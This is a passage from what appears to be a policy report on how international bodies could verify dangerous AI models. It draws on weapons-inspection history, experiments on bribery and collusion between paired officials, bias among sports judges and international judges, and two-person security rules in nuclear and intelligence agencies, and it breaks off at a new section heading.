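American officials took the declaration to Washington and copied it. Inter Press Service reported that Britain and France received copies on Monday, and Russia and China on Tuesday. The officials said they wanted to keep detailed bomb-making information from countries that might be pursuing weapons. Syria was one of the Security Council's ten elected members. Its ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, told reporters that the decision contradicted "every kind of logic the Security Council used to work on", according to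 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

UNMOVIC screened the chemical and biological parts of Iraq's weapons declaration and the IAEA screened the nuclear part, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). The IAEA said the nuclear part had seven volumes, six of them about the programme before 1991. The Council's elected members received the edited version late on 17 December, more than a week after the permanent members had the original. RFE/RL (2002) put the edited version at 3,000 pages. Dawn reported that the permanent members received it too, so the whole Council had at least one text in common.

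The difference in access affected the Council's discussion. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reports that Wehbe attended the closed meeting on the declaration but did not take part, because the elected members could not evaluate a text they had not seen in full. He still insisted that Iraq had cooperated fully. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said there was "no doubt" that the declaration contained omissions. Elected members could not tell whether answers that seemed missing were in the pages that UN experts had removed.

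France, Russia and China also had the full text of the declaration, and all three opposed the rush to war, so the elected members did not have to rely only on British and American readings. These governments had interests of their own, but an elected member could still learn something from the disagreement, which would have been impossible if only one government had seen the full text.

### Libya: two readers and one day

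In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapon programme. It disclosed that it had bomb-building drawings and instructions, which had come from Pakistan. Two IAEA inspectors, Kelley and a French weapons engineer who led the agency's Iraq office, examined them. Both had clearances from their own governments. They had one day with the documents before these went to the United States and Britain.

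Secrecy rules barred the two inspectors from confirming or denying that the drawings were accurate. They could report only that the drawings showed metal and explosive parts consistent with an implosion weapon, in which explosives compress the nuclear material, and that the IAEA was not in a position to judge whether the device would work. A serious drawback of borrowing cleared experts is that their governments' secrecy rules can prevent them from telling the international body what it hired them to find out.

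The inspectors still used what they had learned to work out which machine tools, explosives and other equipment Libya would have needed to make the parts, then looked for that equipment at about 20 facilities. A list of machine tools gives away much less than a blueprint, so people who have seen a secret can also use such a list to direct colleagues who have not.

ElBaradei, who still headed the IAEA, first wanted the drawings destroyed in Libya under observation, but then accepted that they were important legal evidence. The agency refused to store them because it had no procedures for protecting them. IAEA spokesman Mark Gwozdecky said they were secure "under our seal", according to CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*. By 24 January 2004 the drawings were in Washington, where American experts were to open them with UN officials present, according to Voice of America's *Libya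 Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004). Kelley says they legally remain IAEA property. He and his French colleague were in the American ambassador's office in Vienna, with John Bolton, a senior US official, when they were instructed to hand the drawings over.

The seal could show whether anyone had opened the package on the way to Washington, but not who had seen the contents earlier. Libya had given Britain and the United States copies before the IAEA's visit in December 2003, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Kelley says it is impossible to know whether other copies exist. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*, a 2008 IAEA report found that most of the sensitive documents were being digitized into files small enough to email or carry on a memory stick.

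### The sealed archive

When the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007, it had to decide what to do with 16 years of papers on how Iraq had made its weapons. Resolution 1762, which passed with 14 votes and a Russian abstention, required the UN to keep the sensitive parts "under strict control" (United Nations, 2007). UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told Arms Control Today that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with information that could help someone build a weapon. Separating the dangerous pages from the safe ones would therefore have been difficult and slow.

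UNMOVIC planned to edit its archive using the two rules it already applied to published documents, which its acting chairman explained to the UN Security Council in 2007. One rule removed technical information that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. The other removed confidential names, including those of foreign companies, banks, countries and individuals. This second rule protected sources and suppliers, but it could also suit a government for reasons unrelated to safety.

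The UN's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* recommended closing "confidential" papers for 30 years and "strictly confidential" papers for 60. The Secretary-General would then review them every five years, consulting any state that had supplied information in confidence, and could propose to the Council that they be released.

Governments and international organisations, such as the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate, could ask for access sooner. A three-person committee would consider each request and send the Council a recommendation, which would take effect if no member objected. In June 2008 the Secretary-General appointed three senior UN officials to the committee, from the disarmament, legal and political departments, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*.

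These rules protect secrecy far better than they protect the right to re-examine a finding. If each of the Council's 15 members independently had even a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of objecting, more than half of all requests would fail. But unlike the South African files, the papers survive under lock, so historians may eventually be able to judge the inspectors' work.

### Joint seals and managed access

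Inspectors have also developed ways to check evidence without showing all of it to everyone. The simplest is a joint seal. Suppose two governments want to store a box of documents that neither should open alone. They list the contents together, close the box, and each attach a seal. A good seal has a random pattern that even its maker cannot reproduce, such as scratches inside a metal cap. Each government photographs its seal's pattern beforehand and compares the seal with the photograph when the two sides meet again. A mismatch shows that someone has interfered. Someone could still cut the seals off, but they make it much harder to open the box secretly.

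A French-led team used a similar method for computer evidence in Baghdad shortly before the 2003 invasion. It made two exact copies of each hard drive at several Iraqi trading companies, took one copy and left the other with Iraqi officials under an IAEA seal. It also took a digital fingerprint of each drive, so Iraq could expose any tampering with the inspectors' copy. After the invasion, American FBI agents found the sealed drives and asked the IAEA what they were. The agency asked for them back but never got them, according to Kelley.

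Under managed access, the inspectors first say what they need to establish. The host identifies what it wants to protect and covers it, removes it or switches it off. The two sides then agree on a route, a time limit and which instruments the inspectors may carry. If the host closes a room, it has to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, such as a measurement taken at the door. The inspectors record what they could not see and whether the substitute was good enough.

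Inspectors can also choose a few rooms at random from many similar ones. If they pick four rooms out of 20 and the host has hidden something in one, they have a one-in-five chance of finding it. If the forbidden work fills five of the rooms, the chance of finding at least some of it rises to about 72 per cent. Random choice is therefore better at exposing a large programme than a single hidden object.

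Limits can also apply to questions. South Africa opened its sites in 1993 but ruled out questions about foreign suppliers and about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried its bombs. Kelley thought this reasonable and says it did not prevent the IAEA from determining what had happened to the weapons. But the restriction left other governments without an answer about who had helped South Africa.

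### Information barriers

With an information barrier, a machine examines the secret object instead of an inspector. Suppose inspectors need to confirm that a closed container holds the kind of plutonium used in weapons. Detailed radiation readings would confirm this but could also reveal how the host designs its bombs. So the two sides agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the proportion of one form of plutonium is below a set limit. A detector inside a shielded box takes the reading, and a simple computer compares it with the limit. The box then shows a green or red light and erases the reading.

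The host worries that the box contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors worry that it contains a switch that always turns the light green. Both sides need to examine it, but neither wants to leave the other alone with it afterwards.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. According to Kelley, the two governments might have accepted small imperfections when dealing only with each other, but the risk of leaking design information to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons seemed too great. The participants declared the programme a success but never put it into practice.

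#### Britain and Norway

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled one. Norway needed more than Britain's word, but Britain could not show Norway how its warheads worked. Scientists from the two countries designed an information barrier together, so neither had to accept a sealed device from the other. They kept the electronics simple so that both sides could understand them.

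British and Norwegian scientists tested an early version of the measuring device in Norway in 2009. They swapped roles for the exercise, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons playing the inspectors, so nobody had to go near a real weapon. The hosts dismantled a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and the inspectors used seals, escorts and the device to follow the parts through the site. Another exercise in Britain in 2010 focused on managed access, and the scientists later built a version of the device that could check for plutonium.

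Even if both sides design a device together, someone could alter it afterward. One remedy is to build ten identical units and let the inspectors choose one for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has doctored one unit, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors will choose it for the measurement and miss the tampering. If it has doctored all ten, they will certainly find out. This assumes that taking a unit apart always exposes tampering. The inspectors also cannot take apart the unit they used, because the host will not release a device that has measured a real warhead, in case it has stored something secret.

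A green light also cannot prove that the container holds a weapon. A host could put a suitable lump of plutonium in it and keep the real warhead somewhere else. Inspectors also need evidence of where the object came from, such as having watched the host remove it from a missile, and an unbroken record of its movements since. Britain and Norway did not fully solve either problem. They are also allies, and neither had anything to gain by cheating in the exercise.

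### Relying on the powers that can look

Restricting access to nationals of capable states makes everyone else rely on governments with interests of their own. This was a problem in Iraq, even apart from reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for spying. Kelley says that as late as 2003 the United States constantly pressed the Action Team to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues". The issues were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved, so inspections could go on indefinitely. Kelley contradicted his own government's claims about a revived nuclear programme, so a cleared inspector can be independent. But a government that has seen none of the secret evidence has no good way to tell which inspectors are independent.

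Defenders of the restriction can reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it. This reply is convincing for the Libyan drawings, because distrust of American engineers did not give Ireland a right to study a bomb design.

The reply is weaker for much of Iraq's 2002 declaration, which also covered chemical and biological weapons. The treaties that ban those weapons impose the same prohibitions on all their members, including the Security Council's five permanent members. The permanent members nevertheless received those parts in full while the elected members waited for edited copies. Some of the permanent members had useful expertise, but some of the states they excluded presumably did too.

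The restriction means fewer states learn something new, but it does not make the states that already know a secret good at guarding it. Libya's bomb drawings came from Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and the US Army put Iraqi design information on the internet.

An inspection body can depend less on any one power by choosing people to assess evidence from capable states that distrust each other. In Libya, having both French and American inspectors was better than having only an American, especially after their governments had quarrelled over Iraq, though a Russian or Chinese inspector would have reassured more countries. No treaty specifies which states may know how to build a dangerous AI model, so governments that reserved hazardous AI evidence for their own nationals could not claim that the law required it.

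## Experiments and statistics on pairs, groups and national bias

The case for pairing assessors from rival states depends on the assumptions that two people are harder to corrupt than one and that two rivals are harder to corrupt than two compatriots. Economists and psychologists have tested the first assumption in laboratories by giving people chances to take bribes or cheat for money. The most useful evidence on nationality comes from sports judges and members of international courts, who regularly score or judge their own countries. This research bears on collusion and skewed findings, but it cannot show how often people leak, because the participants in the experiments had no secrets to keep and the statistics cover only scores and votes.

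### Bribing two officials

Businesses often call a two-person rule the "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether it reduces bribery in an experiment with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

One participant played a briber, who could send an official up to 12 units of money. The experimenter tripled whatever the briber sent. The official could give two-thirds of the total to the public or keep it all. An official who kept it then decided whether to do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. In most sessions "the public" meant other participants, and in two it meant a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The neutrally worded instructions never mentioned corruption. Participants stayed with the same partners for ten rounds.

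In some groups, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If they had not agreed by the end of the chat, the briber did not get the favour, so either official could veto it.

Lone officials delivered the favour in 25 per cent of possible deals. If two officials had decided independently, as the simple formula for two keyholders assumes, pairs would have delivered it in about 6 per cent. Pairs actually delivered it in 47 per cent when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and in 42 per cent when they had to split the bribe. Bribers offered more when officials had to split the bribe, an average of 4.15 units compared with about 3.2 for a lone official.

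Part of the explanation is that pairs were better at keeping a corrupt bargain. They were more likely than lone officials to reward a large bribe, which encouraged the briber to send another. A briber cannot sue an official who takes the money and does nothing. Schikora counts such cases as failed deals, so the 75 per cent of deals that failed with lone officials included some in which the official kept the bribe and gave nothing in return.

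Objectors also often gave in. When each official received the full amount, the two initially disagreed in 32 per cent of deals, and the briber still got the favour in 73 per cent of those. When they split the bribe, the objector gave in about half the time. More than half of the statements in the chats were arguments for some strategy to keep the bribes coming, and only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. One official wrote, in translation, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit".

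An AI body could protect objectors by having assessors submit sealed individual verdicts before any discussion. If the officials' first choices had been final, deals would have succeeded only when both officials favoured them from the start, which happened in about 24 per cent of deals with full bribes and 22 per cent with split ones. Officials might have chosen differently had they known their first choice would count, and even these rates are not much better than a lone official's. But sealed verdicts take almost no effort, and they would later show who had changed their mind.

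Conversation itself may not have caused the damage. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and reported that communication had no significant effect on them. This is a student's seminar paper and deserves little weight, but it is a reason not to conclude that a ban on talking would solve the problem.

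Schikora's officials were anonymous participants in Munich, playing for a few euros with no risk of being caught. More importantly, they could not report each other for a reward, unlike the supervisors in Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme. They could only block a deal or join in, and blocking it cost them money. The experiment therefore gives serious reason to doubt a two-person rule that relies on a veto alone, but it is much weaker evidence about rivals who would gain by informing on each other.

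*Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the briber's side instead. The principle made no difference when the players met once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A company with several models to assess would deal repeatedly with the same small pool of assessors, so a treaty could require two company officers to approve any payment or private contact. The mixed result suggests this would help only modestly.

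### Cheating with a partner

A pair can also cheat without a briber. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired participants in Germany to roll dice. The first person rolled in private and reported a number. The second person saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each person earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise they earned nothing. Each pair did this 20 times.

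Honest pairs would report a match about 17 per cent of the time. The 20 pairs who shared the profits equally reported one 81.5 per cent of the time, and another 36 people who played both parts alone did so 55 per cent of the time. People therefore cheated a lot when alone, but more with a partner.

Cheating also spread within pairs without any discussion. Five of the first rollers reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five of the second rollers reported a match every time.

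Matches fell sharply, to 41.5 per cent, when the second roller received a fixed €1 per round, but this was still more than twice the honest rate. Fixing the first roller's pay instead had nearly the same effect. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison in Britain with similar results. Doubling the payoffs there did not change how often people cheated. Guaranteeing everyone an extra £2 a round seemed to reduce cheating where the partners shared the profits, but the difference was only marginally significant.

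This supports paying assessors a fixed salary that does not depend on the finding, as UNMOVIC did. A salary from the international body would not be enough if an assessor expected a promotion at home for reaching the finding their country wanted. Two compatriots who both expected that promotion would resemble the pairs who shared the profits. An American and a Chinese assessor would usually expect rewards for opposite findings.

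Neither partner in the dice game could see the other's die, so the game did not test mutual observation. The second roller could suspect a partner who repeatedly reported sixes but could not prove that the partner was lying.

#### What 123 treatments have in common

In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined results from 123 experimental treatments (separate versions of an experiment), involving 10,923 people and 21 tasks. They converted the results to a common scale from 0 per cent, where a group reported honestly, to 100 per cent, where it lied as profitably as possible. The average was about 36 per cent.

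Across all the treatments, Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between groups whose members earned the same from lying and groups whose members did not. This makes Weisel and Shalvi's finding about pay look less secure. Fixed pay is still sensible for assessors, but the evidence that it reduces joint cheating comes mainly from one design. Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two, although simple probability would suggest that adding a third person makes a group more honest.

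Other results are more encouraging. Groups lied about 17 percentage points less when their lies hurt someone other than the experimenter. They also lied about 27 points less in field studies than in laboratories, perhaps because people who sign up for paid experiments care more about money. Assessors would know that a false finding could black out a country, so laboratory rates probably overstate how often they would lie for a few euros, but they might lie more often than those rates suggest if offered a few million.

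In repeated dice games, lying increased as the rounds went on. When the first roller always reported the top number, 68 per cent of second rollers matched it every time, compared with 26 per cent when the first roller did not. An AI body could therefore change the pairs often, before dishonest habits form, though the shortage of qualified testers would make that difficult.

Vetting may matter at least as much as pairing. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gross and De Dreu tested whether participants tended to follow rules, then paired people of the same type. Pairs of rule followers scored 16 per cent on the common scale, compared with 41 per cent for pairs of rule violators. However, a laboratory test of rule-following cannot replace a security check.

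All the experiments that Leib and colleagues analysed excluded detection and punishment to isolate other motives for honesty, so their averages describe what people do when nobody is checking.

### Partners who feel alike

If people cheat more readily with someone they resemble, a team of rivals should cheat less. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues, 2020) tested the premise with 1,080 participants, in a setting where cheating hurt other people.

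In the task Leib and colleagues describe, one person rolls a die and reports the number. A second person sees both the true roll and the report, and then also reports the roll. If the reports match, both people earn the reported amount. If they differ, both earn the lower amount. The second person knows whether the first has lied, as an assessor might when watching a colleague work, and can remove any gain from the lie by telling the truth.

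Irlenbusch and colleagues found that feeling similar to a partner tended to increase cheating when the setting drew attention to the partner, and that feeling similar to the people the cheating would harm tended to reduce it when the setting drew attention to them. They also found that a company code of conduct stressing similarity to fellow employees led to more cheating than one stressing similarity to other members of society.

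This gives some support to pairing an American assessor with a Chinese one, but nationality is only one source of similarity. An American and a Chinese assessor who have each spent ten years testing AI models share a profession, a vocabulary and probably some old colleagues, and may feel more alike than an American tester and an American diplomat. Working together would probably strengthen that feeling, though Polish and Canadian officers in Vietnam became friends without changing sides.

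Rivalry might also make an assessor less concerned about the people a dangerous model could harm, if most of them live in the other country. An AI body could respond by focusing its code of conduct on the hospitals and households that would lose electricity, wherever they are, and leaving out passages about team spirit.

People can also think less of a partner who checks on them closely. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could cheat for money, and assigned each a leader who could check their reports. Participants thought that leaders who checked less often were more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when cheating benefited both the participant and the leader, but not when it came at the leader's expense. An assessor who volunteers to check a colleague may therefore lose that colleague's goodwill.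 If the rules require every check, assessors don't have to explain why they are making one.

*Corrupt Collaboration Around the Globe*, a 2026 conference presentation by Weisel, Ludwig and colleagues, reports on about 11,500 people in 20 countries. In countries with more political fraud, tax evasion and corruption, people who were honest alone were more likely to become dishonest with a partner. The study compares countries, so it does not show what happens when an honest person from one works with a dishonest person from another. An international body could hardly use such a ranking to choose assessors, since the governments near the bottom would refuse to accept its findings.

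None of the experiments described here paired nationals of rival states to protect a real security secret. The similarity result comes closest, but applying it to an American and a Chinese assessor is a large extrapolation. A body could run a cheap trial by giving mixed and single-nationality pairs of professional testers a harmless model to assess and a financial incentive to misreport the result. The trial could not easily recreate the pressure a government can put on its own citizens.

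### Judges who score their own athletes

Sports federations have long asked people from competing countries to reach a joint verdict. In a 2006 paper, the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared ski jumping with figure skating and found that judges in both sports gave athletes from their own country higher marks than the other judges on the panel did.

In ski jumping, the other judges offset a colleague's favouritism towards a compatriot by marking the athlete slightly lower, but in figure skating they tended to give higher marks too. Zitzewitz took this as a sign that skating judges traded votes and formed blocs.

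How the two sports chose their judges may explain some of this. The international ski federation chose the Olympic ski jumping judges centrally, and judges with a record of national bias were less likely to be selected. National federations chose the skating judges, and were more likely to send biased ones. Two sports are not enough to prove that the selection rule caused the difference, especially since ski jumping marks also depend less on taste. Still, the comparison is consistent with Hatt's advice after UNSCOM that an international body should employ its own inspectors. If governments choose which assessors to send, they can reward the ones who help them.

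At the 2002 Salt Lake City Olympics, five of the nine judges in pairs figure skating placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair that many spectators thought had won. The French judge said her federation had pressed her to support the Russians in return for Russian help for a French couple in another event, though she later withdrew the claim. The authorities also awarded the Canadians gold, and suspended the judge and the head of her federation.

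The International Skating Union then hid which judge had given which mark, so that judges who traded votes could not check whether their partners had kept the bargain. But secrecy also prevented journalists and rival teams from spotting bias. In a later study, Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reforms, and the union abandoned anonymity in 2016. Publishing each AI assessor's verdict would likewise help outsiders detect bias, but it would also help a government check that its assessor had obeyed. The skating evidence favours publication, but AI assessors might face threats to their families that skating judges do not.

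#### One biased score, then a trade

A panel can limit the damage from bias by choosing how to combine its scores. Suppose five assessors each score an American model's hacking ability from 0 to 100, and training must halt if the combined score is above 60. Their honest scores are 61, 62, 64, 66 and 68.

The body could combine the five scores using the mean, the median or a trimmed mean. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores, as ski jumping does with its five judges' style marks, and averages the other three.

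Suppose the American assessor, whose honest score is 66, gives 30 to protect the company. In a second case, the Chinese assessor, whose honest score is 62, also gives 30 because the American has promised to do the same for a Chinese model next month.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 61, 62, 64, 66, 68 | 64.2 | 64 | 64.0 |
| One biased: 30, 61, 62, 64, 68 | 57.0 | 62 | 62.3 |
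| Two trading: 30, 30, 61, 64, 68 | 50.6 | 61 | 51.7 |

A single biased assessor reverses the finding if the body uses the mean. The median and the trimmed mean both fall by about two points but stay above 60, and they would fall no further if the American gave 0 instead of 30. One biased assessor could still reverse a very close finding under any of the three methods.

The trade works against the trimmed mean, which discards only one of the two low scores, but not against the median, which equals the lowest score from the three honest assessors. That score is 61 here, but if one of the three had honestly given 58, the median would have been 58 and the company could have gone on training. Three colluding assessors can set the median wherever they like.

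The trade also covers the Chinese model. If its scores are similar, a body that uses the trimmed mean clears two dangerous models instead of one. Rivals are well placed to make such a trade because each has something the other wants, and a balanced team puts them together. Filling the other three places with people from countries without a leading AI company would help, since those members would have no model of their own to protect, though they could still accept some other favour.

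Honest assessors could try to correct for bias themselves, as the ski jumping judges did. The American's false score lowers the total by 36 points, so the other four would each have to add 9 to restore the mean. They would need to know how large the bias was. If they each added 9 and the American had been honest, the mean would be 71.4 instead of 64.2, and a harmless model close to the limit could fail.

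Robust averages can discount the most important result, which matters more for AI than for sport. Suppose four assessors fail to make a model break into the replica grid and score it around 40, while the fifth finds a method that works and scores it 95. The median and the trimmed mean would treat the 95 as an outlier. A body should therefore ask the fifth assessor to repeat the break-in while the others watch, and vote only on questions that a demonstration cannot settle, such as whether three successes in twenty count as "reliable".

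### National judges in international courts

The International Court of Justice has 15 judges and decides legal disputes between states. Judges may sit in cases that involve their own countries, and a party with no national on the bench may appoint a temporary judge (a judge ad hoc). The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach and bars nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state from serving on challenge inspection teams.

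In a 2005 article, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges on the International Court of Justice voted for their own country about 90 per cent of the time. Each case has two sides, so an impartial judge should do so roughly half the time. Some of the gap may reflect selection, because a government can appoint an ad hoc judge who already agrees with its legal position, though this makes little difference to the losing side.

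If both parties have a national on the bench and a simple majority decides, opposing votes from the two nationals cancel out and the other judges settle the case. The votes do not cancel out if a decision requires a fixed number of votes, as in the earlier example of six assessors. An AI treaty that admits nationals of the parties should therefore either use a simple majority or let those nationals speak without voting, as the test-ban treaty's council does.

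Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favoured countries about as rich as their own, and weaker evidence that they favoured countries with similar political systems. This weakens the case for relying on neutral members to settle disputes between rivals. If AI assessors behaved the same way, the French member would tend to favour the United States and the Brazilian member might favour China. A body could at least choose neutral members who did not all favour the same side.

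Erik Voeten found less partisanship at the European Court of Human Rights, which mostly hears complaints by individuals against governments. The judge from the accused country always sits on the panel that decides a full case. In a 2008 article based on recorded dissents, Voeten found no evidence that judges systematically favoured their countries' geopolitical allies or culturally similar states. Judges from formerly communist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments. The judges differed most in how far they thought governments deserved the benefit of the doubt.

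The two courts probably differ partly because the stakes of their cases differ. A government that loses in the human rights court may have to pay compensation and change a law, while one that loses in the International Court of Justice may lose territory to a neighbour. A finding that halts a country's most advanced AI model would be closer to a loss in the International Court of Justice, so the 90 per cent figure is the safer guide to how interested assessors would vote.

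Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. Judges then served six-year terms and needed their government's nomination to serve another. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term. An AI body could copy that rule, but an assessor in her forties would still need a job afterwards, and the main employers in her field would be her own government and the companies she had assessed.

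## Two-person rules in nuclear, intelligence and commercial security

Missile crews, intelligence agencies, casinos and drug makers have used two-person rules for decades to protect secrets and valuables, and auditors and investigators have recorded some of the failures. The stakes are higher than in laboratory experiments, where participants cheat for a few euros in a brief session.

### Two keys and a safe

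Two US Air Force officers staff each underground launch control centre for Minuteman nuclear missiles. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. If the codes match, each officer puts a launch key into a separate slot, and they turn the keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must do the same, so a launch takes four keys.

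The rule works only if several conditions hold. Both officers need authorisation, so that neither can bring in a friend to turn the other key. Both must know the procedure well enough to recognise a wrong step. They must also stay in sight of each other and of whatever they are guarding. The Air Force calls a place with this requirement a "no-lone zone". Finally, it must be impossible for either officer to complete the act alone. If the two key slots were side by side, an officer who overpowered his partner could turn both keys.

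Launch crews only have to judge whether two codes match, which is easy. They do not decide whether a launch is wise. Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer in the 1970s, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. No second person has to approve the president's order. A two-person rule can likewise ensure that AI assessors run the agreed test on the agreed model, but not that the test is hard enough.

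### Rules that followed a theft

Organisations have sometimes adopted two-person rules only after one person had done great damage. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviet Union the settings for American code machines in 1967. After leaving the Navy, he kept supplying them through Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman he had recruited. He also recruited his brother and his son. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

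The Navy then introduced "two-person integrity" for its most sensitive code material. Two authorised people had to be present whenever anyone handled it. Containers needed two combination locks, and nobody could know both combinations. This would have made Walker's original method, copying material alone, much harder. It might also have led him to recruit someone on his own watch. His recruits were a friend and two relatives, and a spy is much less likely to have such close ties to a partner from a rival state.

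#### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Its director, General Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person access system, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms was one of 40 security measures, and in June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

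In 2016 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of the 40 measures at four sites. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, including two-person access, and had not effectively carried out the other three. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the protected rooms. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys. An unlocked rack undermines the two-person rule because someone who entered with a partner can act alone when the partner is briefly inattentive.

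Guarding the room might not stop an administrator who could reach the files over a network. The NSA had a separate measure for monitoring administrators and other privileged users, but it was one of the three that the auditors judged ineffective. An AI body could make the same mistake by posting two rivals beside the test machine while letting a company engineer log in from another building.

The auditors also described how the agency overstated its progress. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, and officials said they no longer had the spreadsheet they had used to keep track. The agency removed some users' privileges, made them reapply and reported a reduction in privileged users, but the number then kept rising. Officials wrote some of the internal reports on the measures after declaring those measures complete. The NSA's technology director said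 the agency had put speed ahead of planning because the danger was urgent, which is a fair defence for 2013 but a weaker one for 2016. The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, so their results do not show how common unlocked racks were across the agency.

The NSA's inspector general then reported the same weakness several times. Nextgov covered the finding in 2018 and Defense One (2019) a year later, and *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) still listed it among the shortcomings. Understaffing may be part of the explanation. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) found that a different operation, which directs surveillance to collection sites, had too few people to carry out two-person validations consistently. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) identifies older unfinished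 recommendations only by number, so outsiders cannot tell from that list whether the agency has fixed the problem in its data centres.

The NSA had money, a captive workforce and a recent disaster to motivate it, yet its inspector general was still finding fault with its two-person rule more than eight years later. A new international body would have less of all three, so it should probably begin with one or two rooms that it can staff properly and let an outside auditor decide when the rule is in force.

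### How often insiders work together

A two-person rule is meant to stop a lone insider, so its value depends partly on how often insiders act in groups. Bunn and Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of crimes. It also cites a survey in which most nuclear security experts agreed that a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet in 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb.

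In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied ten cases of espionage between 1941 and 2001 and seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites. One case in each set involved a group of willing collaborators, so they made up two of the 17 cases, or about 12 per cent.

In the espionage case, Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant, recruited vulnerable junior soldiers into his spy ring. In the nuclear case, a production director at the Elektrokhimpribor plant in Russia recruited eight other employees, including engineers, technicians and finance staff. They diverted 5 to 10 per cent of a valuable isotope solution and hid the loss by adding distilled water to the rest. Other workers justified the theft by saying there was no other way to make money. In a third case, the director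 of a Russian radioisotope factory coerced his subordinates into falsifying customs forms. If this case is counted, the total is three out of 17.

A two-person rule could stop fewer thefts than the 90 per cent these proportions suggest, because many of the lone insiders never faced a working rule and some might have found a partner if they had. The rule would also increase the share of thefts committed by groups. Suppose that 90 of every 100 thefts involve one person and ten involve a group, and that the rule stops 80 per cent of the lone thieves but none of the groups. Groups would then commit more than a third of the 28 remaining thefts, and an organisation that designed its other defences only for lone insiders would be poorly prepared for them.

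Camp and Williams count two failures of the two-person rule among the seven nuclear cases, but they only assume that it failed in one of them, at a Belgian power station where nobody ever identified the saboteur. The clearer failure was at Luch, a Russian plant where the engineer Leonid Smirnov took small amounts of highly enriched uranium whenever his colleagues left the room. By 1992 he had 1.5 kilograms. The plant did not know any was missing, and the police caught him by chance in a case about stolen batteries.

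Seven of the ten spies gathered their information in the course of normal duties. In slides on the same research, Camp and Williams (2020) list how each of them did it. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba, memorised classified information that she read at work, so a colleague at the next desk would only have seen her reading.

The 17 cases are a poor guide to how often two-person rules succeed. The researchers chose the espionage cases for their lessons, and the nuclear set contains nearly every case published in detail. As with the inspection teams, thefts that were deterred leave no case to study.

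#### When both people are honest

Coercion can defeat a two-person rule even when both people are loyal. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves forced two managers to help by kidnapping their families. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

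Mixing nationalities would help against this kind of coercion. A gang that can hold two families hostage in Northern Ireland would find it much harder to hold one in Ohio and another in Chengdu on the same night. The body could also let any keyholder lock the system for a day without giving a reason, so that someone under threat could stop the theft. Governments would have to accept that an assessor might misuse this power to delay a test.

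### What casinos and drug makers add

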